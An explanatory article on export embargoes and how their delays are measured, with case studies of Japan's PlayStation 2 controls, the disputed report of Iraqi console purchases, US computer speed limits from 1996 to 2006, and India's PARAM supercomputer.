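# Technology export embargoes since the PlayStation 2 and how long they delayed their targets

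## How an export embargo works and how its delay is counted

An export control is a rule that a listed product may leave a country only under a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. An embargo is a government's refusal to let a product or technology be supplied to a country, company or institution, either by banning the sale outright or by denying licences. Since the early 1990s governments have refused their rivals rocket engines, satellites, thermal cameras, supercomputers and the machines that print computer chips. Nearly all of these have both military and civilian buyers, and a seller can rarely tell from an order which kind of buyer placed it.

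The American system matters most, because so much of the world's advanced electronics depends on American designs, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines dual-use items as those with civilian uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The regulations also cover purely civilian items, and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the State Department's separate arms rules.

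### Licences, thresholds and the Entity List

An exporter first works out whether an item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies that phrase to nearly everything in the United States, nearly every item of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign-made goods. These items fall under BIS's jurisdiction but do not necessarily need a licence. To find out whether one is needed, the exporter looks for the item's classification number on the Commerce Control List and checks that entry against the destination, the intended use and the buyer. Items without an entry are classified as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence unless the country, the buyer or the use is restricted.

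Many entries contain a threshold, the technical level above which a product needs a licence. For computers, it is a figure for peak calculating speed. A threshold stays fixed until officials change it, while products keep improving, so ordinary goods can come to exceed it. The PlayStation 2 came under Japanese export rules this way in 2000. If officials raise the threshold, the target may freely buy products it could not get a year earlier. Manufacturers can also design products to fall just below the threshold.

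Other controls apply to particular buyers. In February 1997 BIS first published the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. BIS originally used it to warn of organisations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but has since widened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, since updated), some organisations need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and others only for certain items. The most common policy on licence applications is a presumption of denial, and a listing on those terms amounts to an embargo.

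A listing covers an organisation's branches but not automatically its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS adopted a rule to close that gap in September 2025. According to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the rule would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50% or more, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies would be enough. BIS suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, the date to which the United States and China also extended their trade truce.

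### Foreign products that depend on American technology

One country's embargo achieves little if another country sells the same thing. This problem, called foreign availability, may make American controls ineffective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*. The United States has tried to reduce the problem by applying its own rules to goods that other countries make.

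A foreign-made product generally becomes subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value, or 10% if it is going to one of the few countries under the tightest restrictions. For some sensitive items, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American content. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011) bring a foreign-made item under the EAR when it is the direct product of specified technology or software. They also cover an item made in a plant that is itself such a direct product, or that has a major component that is. A chip designed by a Taiwanese company and made in a Taiwanese factory can therefore need an American licence if one essential machine in the factory is a direct product of the specified technology.

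In *Out of Control*, a critical law-journal comment, Teter (2026) traces the rule to 1959. Until 2020 it applied only if the finished product was of a kind the US government had identified as a security risk, was based on certain American technology, and was going to particular destinations. In 2020 the first Trump administration dropped the condition about the finished product for certain companies on the Entity List, most notably the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. For those buyers the rule now covers old laptops and cars. Teter argues that this probably breaks international law, and that it is hard to reconcile with an American statute that calls for unilateral controls to be narrow, but expects court challenges to fail.

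The wider rule takes away what is often the easiest substitute, an equivalent product from a third country. It applies only if the factories there depend on American technology.

### Agreements among supplier countries

During the Cold War the main suppliers acted together through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which dates from 1949 and had 17 members by its end: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty and worked by consensus. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), this gave any member a veto over another's sales to the Soviet bloc or China, though in practice it was usually the United States that used it. The members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement. By the Arrangement's own account,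 33 countries, including Russia, agreed on its founding document in July 1996, and its control lists took effect that November. It now has 42 members and names no target countries. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes that members have no veto over one another's exports. A member may sell an item that another has just refused to sell, though it must give notice afterwards if the item is sensitive.

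The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in April 1987, is a voluntary agreement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and the means of making them. Here too, no member can veto another's sale. The regime's central threshold is a rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Its founders based these figures on the weight of an early nuclear warhead and the shortest distance for a strategic strike. Since 1993 the regime has also covered missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, exports of complete systems and their major parts face a "strong presumption to deny", the guidelines forbid the export of production plants, and members treat materials and small components more leniently because many have civilian uses. The regime also covers space launchers,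 because much the same rocket can carry a satellite or a warhead.

The Association notes that observers credit the regime with slowing or stopping several programmes, including a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing together, while Iran, India, North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs. That credit depends on a judgement about what Argentina, Egypt and Iraq would have built if nobody had refused them technology. Every attempt to measure an embargo's effect involves the same difficulty.

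### Designing a chip and manufacturing it

Many recent embargoes concern computer chips, and many firms in that industry either design chips or make them, but not both. Designers use specialised software to lay out the transistors and the wiring between them. A factory then prints this layout onto a disc of silicon in layers, using light and chemicals in hundreds of steps. Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI, designs chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to make them.

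A process node is one generation of a factory's chip manufacturing process. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension on the chip but is now closer to a label. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and generally uses less electricity for the same calculation.

A country can have excellent chip designers but no factory able to make their designs. The same chip made on an older manufacturing process is larger, uses more power, and is often slower. An embargo on finished chips is therefore a different obstacle from an embargo on foreign factories' services or chipmaking machines, which are usually much harder to replace.

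### The dates that make up a delay

An embargo can serve its purpose without lasting forever. The American controls on AI chips aimed to slow Chinese progress, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have historically had little long-run success in stopping a technology from spreading. If that is right, we should measure how long they delay that spread.

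The delay is the time between the date when the target would have had a capability without the control and the date when it did have it. The later date depends on what counts as having the capability, and there are three reasonable answers:

- The first working substitute is the earliest thing that does the job at all, even if it is slow, costly or unreliable.
- Equal performance comes when a substitute matches the product that the seller refused.
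- Equal quantity comes when the target can get as many as it needs at a cost it can bear.

An embargoed country can match a restricted product's performance years before it can match the production volume. In a 2026 comparison, Huawei's Ascend 910C was only marginally weaker than Nvidia's H200, but Chinese makers' production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025.

The earlier date, when the target would have had the item without the embargo, is called the counterfactual date, and nobody can observe it. The best evidence for it is a signed contract with a delivery date. Without one, the estimate may rest on a licence application, a schedule the target drew up before the ban, or the experience of a similar buyer whom nobody refused. Often the evidence supports only a range of a year or more. Sometimes a ban causes no delay, because the target had no money for the item or no plan to buy it.

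The measured delay depends heavily on these choices. In an invented example, a country orders twenty machines, and the seller's government refuses the licence in January 2010. Without the refusal, the first machine would have arrived in July 2010 and the last in July 2011.

| Invented example | Without the ban | With the ban | Delay | Time since the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working substitute | July 2010 | January 2012 | 18 months | 24 months |
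| Equal performance | July 2010 | January 2014 | 42 months | 48 months |
| Equal quantity at bearable cost | July 2011 | January 2017 | 66 months | 84 months |

A critic of this embargo could use the table to argue that the delay was only eighteen months, and a defender could use the same table to argue that it was five and a half years.

Counting from the day of the ban overstates each delay here by between six and eighteen months. The error is larger when the target had already begun its own project. Suppose the country started building its own machine in January 2007, never meant to import any, and finished on schedule in January 2012. The machine came two years after the ban, but the ban didn't delay it. The two-year figure also understates how long a country needs to replace a denied product, since the work took five years.

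Many targets import machines while also trying to build their own, so their delay is counted in two ways. The delay in using a machine is measured from the date the import would have arrived. The delay in making one is measured from the domestic project's original finishing date, and it can be negative, meaning the project finished early, if the embargo brought it more money.

### From a lag in months to a gap in performance

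By the time the target matches the denied product, sellers usually offer a better one. The target then trails the frontier, the best product that unrestricted buyers can get, by some number of months. How much this lag matters depends on how fast the frontier moves.

Suppose performance at the frontier doubles every *d* months. Starting from a level F₀, it reaches F₀ × 2^(t/d) after *t* months. A target that trails by *L* months has what the frontier had *L* months earlier, which is F₀ × 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing the one by the other gives the ratio between them:

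frontier ÷ target = 2^(L/d)

The starting level and the date cancel out of the ratio, so a constant lag means a constant ratio. The absolute gap, however, doubles every *d* months, because it equals the frontier's performance multiplied by the fixed fraction 1 − 2^(−L/d). For example, if the frontier doubles every 12 months and the target stays 24 months behind, the ratio is 2^(24/12), or 4.

| Invented example | Frontier | Target | Ratio | Absolute gap |
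|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 25 | 4 | 75 |
| After 2 years | 400 | 100 | 4 | 300 |
| After 4 years | 1,600 | 400 | 4 | 1,200 |

The target is still 24 months behind the frontier, but the gap in raw performance is sixteen times what it was. With the same lag, the frontier's performance would be 2 times the target's if it doubled every 24 months, and 16 times if it doubled every 6 months.

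The formula also works in reverse, converting a performance gap into a delay. If a target's best product has a third of the frontier's performance, and performance in the field doubles every 12 months, the target is about 19 months behind (12 × log₂ 3).

An embargo may cause only part of a lag. If the target in the table would have trailed by 6 months without the embargo, the embargo accounts for 18 of the 24 months, and for a factor of about 2.8 out of the total factor of 4. The formula also assumes steady doubling, which no industry keeps up indefinitely.

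The widening gap matters when the two sides compete directly and more performance always helps. But a weapons designer who needs a certain speed for a certain calculation only has to get a computer that fast, however much faster the newest computers are.

### What a target can do

A target can respond to an embargo in several ways, often in more than one at a time.

- It can stock up before the control takes effect.
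- It can buy a weaker version that falls below the threshold.
- It can join many permitted computers into a cluster, so that they work on one problem together.
- It can design its own version of the denied product.
- It can buy a comparable product from a maker outside the control.
- It can learn to build the product from the ground up, including the materials and skills behind it.
- It can buy through a company in a third country that passes on goods it imported legally.
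- It can rent the use of the product where the product is legal, for instance a computer in a foreign data centre.
- It can change its methods so that it needs less of the product, or give up the project.

Governments are poorly placed to stop several of these workarounds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American chip controls depend on the ability to detect diversion through third countries, block access through rented computers and prevent the pooling of weaker chips, but don't provide it. Other critics worry more about home-grown replacements. In a 2024 study of the chip controls cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch warn that Chinese "design-out" and "design-around", together with circumvention, could make the controls "less effective as a longer-term barrier".

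The target's response also affects which dates are worth counting. A smuggled or rented original performs as well as the denied product from the first day, so only quantity and cost are uncertain. All three dates usually matter for a home-made substitute, and the first is a poor predictor of the last.

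## Controls on a consumer product: the PlayStation 2

Sony began selling the PlayStation 2, a games console that also played DVD films, in Japan on 4 March 2000. It cost 39,800 yen, and customers bought about 980,000 in three days. Within weeks, newspapers around the world reported that Japan's trade ministry required a licence to export it because its parts might help to guide a missile. No games console had come under Japan's export control law before, according to a Kyodo news agency report carried in Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000). The year before, American export controls had similarly affected Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer because it reached their speed threshold.

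### Encryption in March, missile guidance in April

The first reports concerned the console's memory card, which used a copy-protection system called MagicGate to encrypt data so that users could not copy protected music and video. Game Developer, a trade publication, reported that neither the console nor the card could leave Japan without special permission because of this encryption, and that the ministry would issue a permit before Sony began sales in Europe and North America that autumn. According to Legends Revealed's *Did Iraq Really Use Playstation 2 to Help Develop Their Weapon Systems?*, a later fact-check, Japanese exporters needed approval for anything stronger than 56-bit encryption, and the PlayStation 2 used 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the console was far over the limit.

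Such rules were common at the time. IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, noted that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control exports of encryption products to sponsors of terrorism, countries of concern and conflict zones. It also noted that American industry had strongly opposed such controls and that the United States relaxed its own in January 2000, two months before the console went on sale.

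The missile story broke on Sunday 16 April, when the Japanese newspapers Mainichi and Asahi reported that the console could have military uses. The ministry had put the console and its memory card in a category whose name translates as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". Military analysts gave the example of the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that has to process images at high speed to stay on course. The Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* instead described a missile that sends camera pictures to a distant operator who steers it, which doesn't need much image processing on board.

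The PlayStation 2's processor could do the kind of arithmetic used in missile guidance, but the console was far from a complete guidance system. According to a recent retelling on the technology website Make Tech Easier, a missile builder would also have needed special sensors, custom interfaces, rewritten software, and a way to protect the console from vibration and extreme temperatures.

The ministry had recent reasons to worry about civilian goods. Investigators had found Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment in a North Korean submarine that the South Korean military sank in December 1998. In January 2000 Japanese police arrested two men on suspicion of shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran.

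The ministry may not have acted twice. Hong (2000), in *Loosened Controls*, describes an encryption control in early March and "further sanctions" in April. But a ministry official confirmed to Reuters that the controls dated from March, according to Chang (2000), in *Sony*, and a company spokeswoman said that Sony had known of them since the launch. Gamer.nl, a Dutch games site, relayed a notice on Sony's Japanese website that gave 18 June 1999 as the date from which the law applied. Most likely, one set of controls covered the console from its first day on sale, and the press learned of the two grounds for them about a month apart.

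### One console without a licence, two with

Shipments of controlled goods worth more than 50,000 yen, about $472 at the time, needed a licence from the ministry. A console cost 39,800 yen ($376), so the requirement applied to anyone exporting two or more. Some Reuters reports wrongly put the limit at "more than two consoles". According to Asahi, anyone who exported two without permission risked up to five years in prison or a fine of $18,900.

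A tourist could therefore take one PlayStation 2 home, while Sony needed a permit for any commercial shipment. Sony spokesman Kenichi Fukunaga told reporters that weekend that the company expected to get one, and that other Sony products had come under the same law before. In Chang's report, dated 19 April, a spokeswoman for Sony's games subsidiary said the company already had permission for the United States and Europe. Officials there described the controls as little more than additional paperwork.

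The ministry backed down almost immediately. On Tuesday 18 April, two days after the newspaper stories, Kyodo quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, as saying, "It is, after all, a general-purpose product, and we have simplified the procedures." The quotation appears in DVD Review's *Do they know what they want?* and in Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000).

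Hong took this to mean that the ministry had reclassified the console as a general-purpose product. That is doubtful, because the April category already had "general-purpose products" in its name, and Fukaya spoke only of procedures. The control list in Japan's *Export Trade Control Order* (1949) sets out which goods need permission for which regions, so officials can ease exports to friendly countries while still requiring a licence elsewhere. Make Tech Easier claims, without naming a source, that by May 2000 the restrictions remained only for Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. That would fit the way the order works. It is unclear when the licence requirement lapsed.

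Japan never banned exports of the PlayStation 2, though many retellings call the episode a ban. ArtsJournal's *War Games*, citing the Melbourne newspaper The Age, reported that Japan had restricted "all exports" of the console. Out-Law, a British legal news service, reported that Japan had classified it as a military weapon, but the category covered dual-use goods. The Independent's *Sony's Trojan Horse* (2000) attributed the console's fast graphics to its memory card, which confused two separate grounds for the controls, the card's encryption and the graphics hardware's potential use in missiles.

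### The report that Iraq had bought 4,000

*Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000), published by the American news site WorldNetDaily on 19 December 2000, cited a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. According to the report, buyers had acquired as many as 4,000 consoles in the United States and shipped them to Iraq within two or three months. Unnamed military intelligence sources said that the FBI and the US Customs Service were investigating. One of them thought that 12 to 15 linked consoles could control a drone, and Iraq was working on drones that might carry chemical weapons. Others suggested that larger groups of consoles could calculate missile trajectories or estimate the yield of a nuclear weapon.

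The story depended on a gap in the United Nations sanctions on Iraq. According to Farah, these barred nearly all computer hardware but not games consoles, and Jordanian and Turkish inspectors rarely opened shipments of under 100 pounds. Huffman (2000), in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations*, a wire story for United Press International, also explained that consoles counted as toys, which officials did not examine closely. The gap was probably more in enforcement than in law, because the Security Council's 1990 resolution had barred the sale of almost everything to Iraq except medicine and food, and later exceptions covered approved civilian supplies. Customs officers looking for computers may still let toys through, and since 2022 they have had the same trouble with household electronics bound for Russia.

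Some of the details are hard to believe. The console went on sale in the United States on 26 October, 54 days before the story appeared, and shops were short of it throughout that time. The Japan Times reported in an editorial the following January that Sony officials thought it unlikely anyone could have bought so many. At a little over four pounds each, 4,000 consoles weigh more than 16,000 pounds, so keeping each parcel under 100 pounds would take at least 160 parcels. A government could manage that, but it would be a lot of effort for a machine that could not yet do the job.

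Sceptics responded within days. Out-Law, citing the news site ZDNet, quoted an unnamed source close to British intelligence who called the DIA's concern "complete cobblers" and said that Iraq had no shortage of PC hardware. If so, Iraq had little reason to want the consoles. The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* traced the story to WorldNetDaily and compared it with a scare in the early 1980s that the Soviet military was buying Sinclair home computers to control its missiles.

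Huffman found two critics willing to be named. Eric Newhouse, a manager at a games review site, said that the console, as sold, could not link processors in parallel, and that an ordinary powerful computer would be better for calculating missile trajectories. John Carey, a defence consultant, said that Iraq's old Soviet-era missiles were too inaccurate for computers to make much difference. Neither man is an ideal authority on supercomputing, but Newhouse's point about linking is easy to check.

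In 2012, Legends Revealed judged the story that Iraq bought PlayStation 2s to be false. One of its reasons, that Japan had approved the console's export, is weak because approval for America and Europe implies nothing about Iraq. Its better reason is that Iraq never did anything visible with the consoles. This does not prove that none reached Baghdad, but the public evidence for the purchase consists of one document that the DIA never published and the word of a few anonymous officials.

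### Speed, memory and networking

Sony rated the console's processor, the Emotion Engine, at 6.2 billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with fractional parts) a second, the usual measure of speed in scientific computing. Simply multiplying that figure by 4,000 consoles gives 24.8 trillion a second. The world's fastest supercomputer in late 2000 was ASCI White, which the American nuclear weapons laboratories used, and its theoretical peak was about 12.3 trillion. On paper, then, Iraq would have owned a machine twice as fast for the price of 4,000 game consoles.

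Memory is one reason the sum is misleading. Each console had 32 megabytes, so 4,000 of them had 128 gigabytes, in 4,000 separate pieces. ASCI White had about 6 terabytes, nearly fifty times as much. A physical simulation has to store the state of every point it models, so a machine with little memory can only run small or coarse simulations. The sum also ignores precision. The Emotion Engine reached its rated speed on 32-bit numbers, which are precise enough for game graphics, but large scientific calculations usually need 64 bits to keep rounding errors from accumulating.

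Networking was the worst obstacle. To simulate an explosion on many machines, a programmer assigns each one a block of space. After every small time step, each machine needs data from the edges of the neighbouring blocks. If the connections are slow, the processors spend most of their time waiting, and without connections the method does not work. The PlayStation 2 on sale in December 2000 had no network connection, and The Independent had written that summer that its owners had "nothing much to plug into" its ports. Farah conceded this in a way by mentioning a hard drive and internet interface that Sony planned for the following year.

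Some tasks need no network, such as calculating a separate missile trajectory on each console and comparing the results by hand. But any cheap PC could do this too, with more memory and existing software. The claim that a dozen or so consoles could fly a drone has the same weakness, because basic flight control needs far less computing than one PlayStation 2 offered.

### Console clusters that did work

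Linking consoles became practical once Sony sold a kit with a hard drive, a network adapter and a version of the Linux operating system, which let owners write and run their own programs. The kit went on sale in Japan in 2001 and elsewhere in 2002. In 2003 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, linked 70 rack-mounted PlayStation 2s through a fast network switch. The cluster cost about $50,000 at retail prices, and the centre's researchers thought it might reach half a trillion operations a second. Seventy consoles at Sony's rating come to 434 billion, so the researchers' estimate looks like a rounded peak figure, not a measured speed. The consoles' small memory remained a handicap.

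The US Air Force later did the same thing on a larger scale. In 2010 its research laboratory in Rome, New York, unveiled the Condor Cluster, which combined about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles with 168 graphics processors and 84 ordinary servers. The laboratory meant to use it for work such as processing radar images. The Air Force put its speed at 500 trillion operations a second, or half a petaflop, though the graphics processors contributed a good part of that. By the Air Force's account, the cluster cost about $2 million, a small fraction of the price of a comparable conventional machine.

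Earlier that year, Sony had issued a software update that removed the option of running Linux on the PlayStation 3. The Air Force laboratory could keep its existing consoles on the old software, but it could not use newer ones as replacements. Any government that relies on consumer goods might face a similar problem.

### Who lost time

The export controls caused Sony no identifiable delay. As planned, it launched the console in America and Europe in the autumn of 2000, on 26 October and 24 November. A shortage of a crucial part, which The Independent had reported in July, held back sales. For about six weeks, from the Japanese launch to Fukaya's announcement, people who wanted to ship several consoles abroad privately faced the strict form of the licence requirement, though they could still send one at a time.

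The delay to the users the ministry feared cannot be measured, because there is no known date by which they would otherwise have finished a project. Nobody has produced an order, a contract or a design for a missile that was to contain a PlayStation 2. The only candidate for a delayed project is the one in the Iraq story. Even if that story is entirely true, the buyers got their consoles in American shops within weeks of the American launch, after which Japanese permits no longer mattered. They would then have had to wait until 2001 at the earliest for Sony's kit, and to write their own software. The Illinois cluster, which was legal to build, did not run until 2003.

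The rule was also poorly suited to the danger that prompted it. According to newspaper reports, consoles could leave Japan one at a time without a licence, and a single console would have been enough for a missile.

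## Joining permitted computers together: US speed limits from 1996 to 2006

While Japan's PlayStation 2 controls covered a single product, the United States required a licence to export any computer whose speed exceeded the limit for the buyer's country. For civilian sales to China, India and Russia, that limit rose from 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1996 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. Throughout those years, a buyer could link several slower machines, none of which needed a licence, and make them work as one.

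The limits were in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure the Commerce Department had used since 1991. Manufacturers calculated a computer's rating from its design, mostly from the clock rate of its processors, rather than by timing it on a real task. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress.

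### A limit for each group of countries

The Bureau of Export Administration (BIS from 2002) sorted every country into one of four "computer tiers" in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The US government worried more about purchases by countries in higher-numbered tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Speed above which an export needed a licence, January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit |
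| 2 | South Korea, Hungary, Poland, South Africa, much of South-East Asia | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Almost no exports at any speed |

Tier 4 was effectively an embargo. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives its control level as 6 MTOPS, when the Pentium III processor in an ordinary PC was rated at about 930 to 2,630.

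The Bureau based the Tier 3 limits on two judgements. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on sale around the world within two years, so it saw no point in trying to stop them, and it thought computers of 10,000 MTOPS and above had many strategic uses. The civilian limit therefore lay between the speeds the government could not control and those it most wanted to control. The second judgement had been dropped by 1999, when the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* reported that the national security agencies had found no definite line between speeds that were useful for military purposes and those that were not. From then on, officials based the limit on the speeds of computers about to go on sale.

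Exporters still needed a licence to sell a computer below the limit to an organisation working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. Under the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, they also had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence.

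### From 7,000 to 190,000

The civilian limit for Tier 3 did not move for three and a half years. It then rose five times in thirty months.

| Announced | In force | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | August 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | March 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 from August 2000 |
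| August 2000 | October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

If a limit rises from F₁ to F₂ in *t* months, its doubling time is *t* ÷ log₂(F₂ ÷ F₁). From January 1996 to January 2002 the civilian limit grew 27-fold, doubling every 15 months. In the last 17 months of that period, from August 2000, it grew 6.8-fold, doubling about every 6 months. The military limit started lower and reached the same level, so it doubled about every 11 months over the six years. The rise began before 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) records that until February 1994 the rules counted any computer of 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer. The January 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS was nearly a thousand times higher.

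Officials raised the limit faster than chips were improving in 2001 because they also expected ordinary computers to contain more processors. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available in early 2001. They chose 190,000 because industry had told them that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002. That works out at about 3,250 MTOPS per processor in the first case and 5,900 in the second, so most of the increase came from the fourfold rise in the number of processors.

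The President's justification for the increase to 190,000 named ten companies as makers of the 32-processor servers, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only Unisys was producing one when GAO staff asked the ten in May 2002. Some of the others planned to begin in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one because they saw no software or buyers for such a powerful server. The Commerce Department could have formally assessed foreign availability before the increase, but its officials said industry had made its case informally.

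### The Power Mac G4

Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. Its processor's vector unit, which performs the same operation on several numbers at once, took the machine past 2,000 MTOPS. Apple welcomed this and used it in its marketing. Steve Jobs, who ran the company, presented the machine as a supercomputer whose export the government restricted, and a television commercial showed tanks surrounding it while a narrator claimed that the government had classified it as a weapon.

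The rule was much milder than Apple's commercial suggested. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force since 3 August, let Apple sell the G4 freely in Tiers 1 and 2, where the limits were far higher. A civilian buyer in China could get one if the exporter gave ten days' notice and no department objected. Sales of the G4 to military or weapons-related buyers in Tier 3 needed a licence. So did all sales of it to India before 22 December 1999, when the licence exception that allowed the notice procedure was extended to India, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a Commerce Department web page. Neither the G4 nor the Pentium PCs that the commercial called harmless could be sold to Tier 4. The G4 was not classified as a weapon, because it came under the Commerce Department's dual-use rules and not the State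 Department's rules on arms. It was not officially a supercomputer either, because the Bureau had deleted that word from its regulations in 1996.

The notice requirement was still a nuisance for a company that sold to the public. It applied to about fifty countries, including Israel, and the exporter had to fill in the same form as for a licence, with details of the buyer.

The government had decided to lift the requirement before Apple launched the computer. On 1 July, President Clinton announced that the notice level and the military limit would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, partly because the White House expected companies to sell single chips faster than 2,000 MTOPS by the end of the year. But the 1998 Act gave Congress six months to review such a change, so the old figures remained in force until 23 January 2000. According to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Again Relaxes Export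 Controls on Supercomputers*, the administration asked Congress in July 1999 and again the following February to cut the wait to one month, and Congress ignored the first request. The G4 was subject to the rule for less than five months. A civilian buyer in China lost about ten days. One in India had to apply for a licence or wait almost four months for the notice procedure, and a military buyer who waited for the limit to rise lost five months at most.

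### How to build a cluster

Building a cluster takes a few steps:

1. Buy a number of standard PCs, each below the limit, with a network card for every machine and a switch to connect them.
2. Install an operating system such as Linux, which is free to download, and software that lets programs on different machines send each other data.
3. Divide the problem among the machines and have neighbours exchange data after every time step, as a simulation on linked game consoles would have required. At each step, all the machines wait for the slowest.

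The ratings of the separate machines do not simply add up. Suppose a fraction *s* of the work cannot be divided, so that one machine has to do it while the others wait. With *n* machines, the whole job runs faster than on one machine by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

If 1% of the work cannot be divided, 100 machines are about 50 times as fast as one, 1,000 machines are only about 91 times as fast, and no number of machines can be 100 times as fast. Waiting for data has a similar effect, which can grow with the cluster if the network is slow. But some problems divide almost perfectly. For example, a codebreaker trying millions of keys can give each machine its own range, so the machines hardly need to communicate.

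### India's PARAM

Ten years before clusters began to worry Washington, India responded to an American refusal by joining processors together. In the mid-1980s it had tried to buy a Cray X-MP, a powerful American supercomputer, but the US government feared the machine would help India's nuclear and missile programmes. After long negotiations, the US approved a weaker model for weather forecasting, which began work in New Delhi at the end of the decade. Retellings often omit this weaker machine and mention only the refusal.

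In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years to build a parallel computer. The Centre delivered the first PARAM in 1991. It contained many transputers, processors that the British company Inmos had designed with built-in links for connecting to one another. Indian engineers designed the machine and much of its software, but they used processors that were freely on sale. The project would have taken far longer if India had needed to make its own.

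The first working substitute came about three years late, assuming the more powerful Cray would have arrived in about 1988. The 1988 date is a guess, because the sale never got as far as a delivery schedule. The weather forecasters lost less, because they got the smaller Cray.

Later PARAM models used American microprocessors. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), US Energy Department officials believed that these models could reach about 2,000 MTOPS, though India did not allow them to be tested. By then China had used American technology to build at least two series of fast computers, the Galaxy and the Dawning, which US officials put at about 2,500 MTOPS initially. Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, according to one official. All three countries made such machines only in small numbers, and their quality was lower than that of American, Japanese and European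 ones.

### Clusters of 70,000 MTOPS

The Commerce Department's advisory committee on computers reported in May 1999 that engineers had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. The limit for civilian buyers in China was 7,000 MTOPS when the committee reported and 28,000 when GAO published the finding in December 2000. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Officials at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build clusters. An Indian computing centre on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design.

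Los Alamos officials also stressed that a cluster is harder to run than to build. A large computing centre must schedule hundreds of waiting jobs and move data between the processors, the disks and the archive. Manufacturers of large computers supplied software to do this, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand. Livermore thought this would trouble India and China less than the United States, because they had plenty of skilled workers at low wages. Some problems would not run well on a cluster, such as those that cannot be divided into parts and battlefield calculations that need an immediate answer.

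The figure of 70,000 MTOPS probably overstates what the clusters could do. Livermore estimated that linking computers added only 10 to 30% to their price, but that the cluster performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. If that ratio also holds between machines with the same rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster did the work of a purpose-built computer rated at about 23,000 MTOPS at most. A civilian buyer in China could import a computer with that rating without a licence by late 2000, but in May 1999 it was more than three times the limit.

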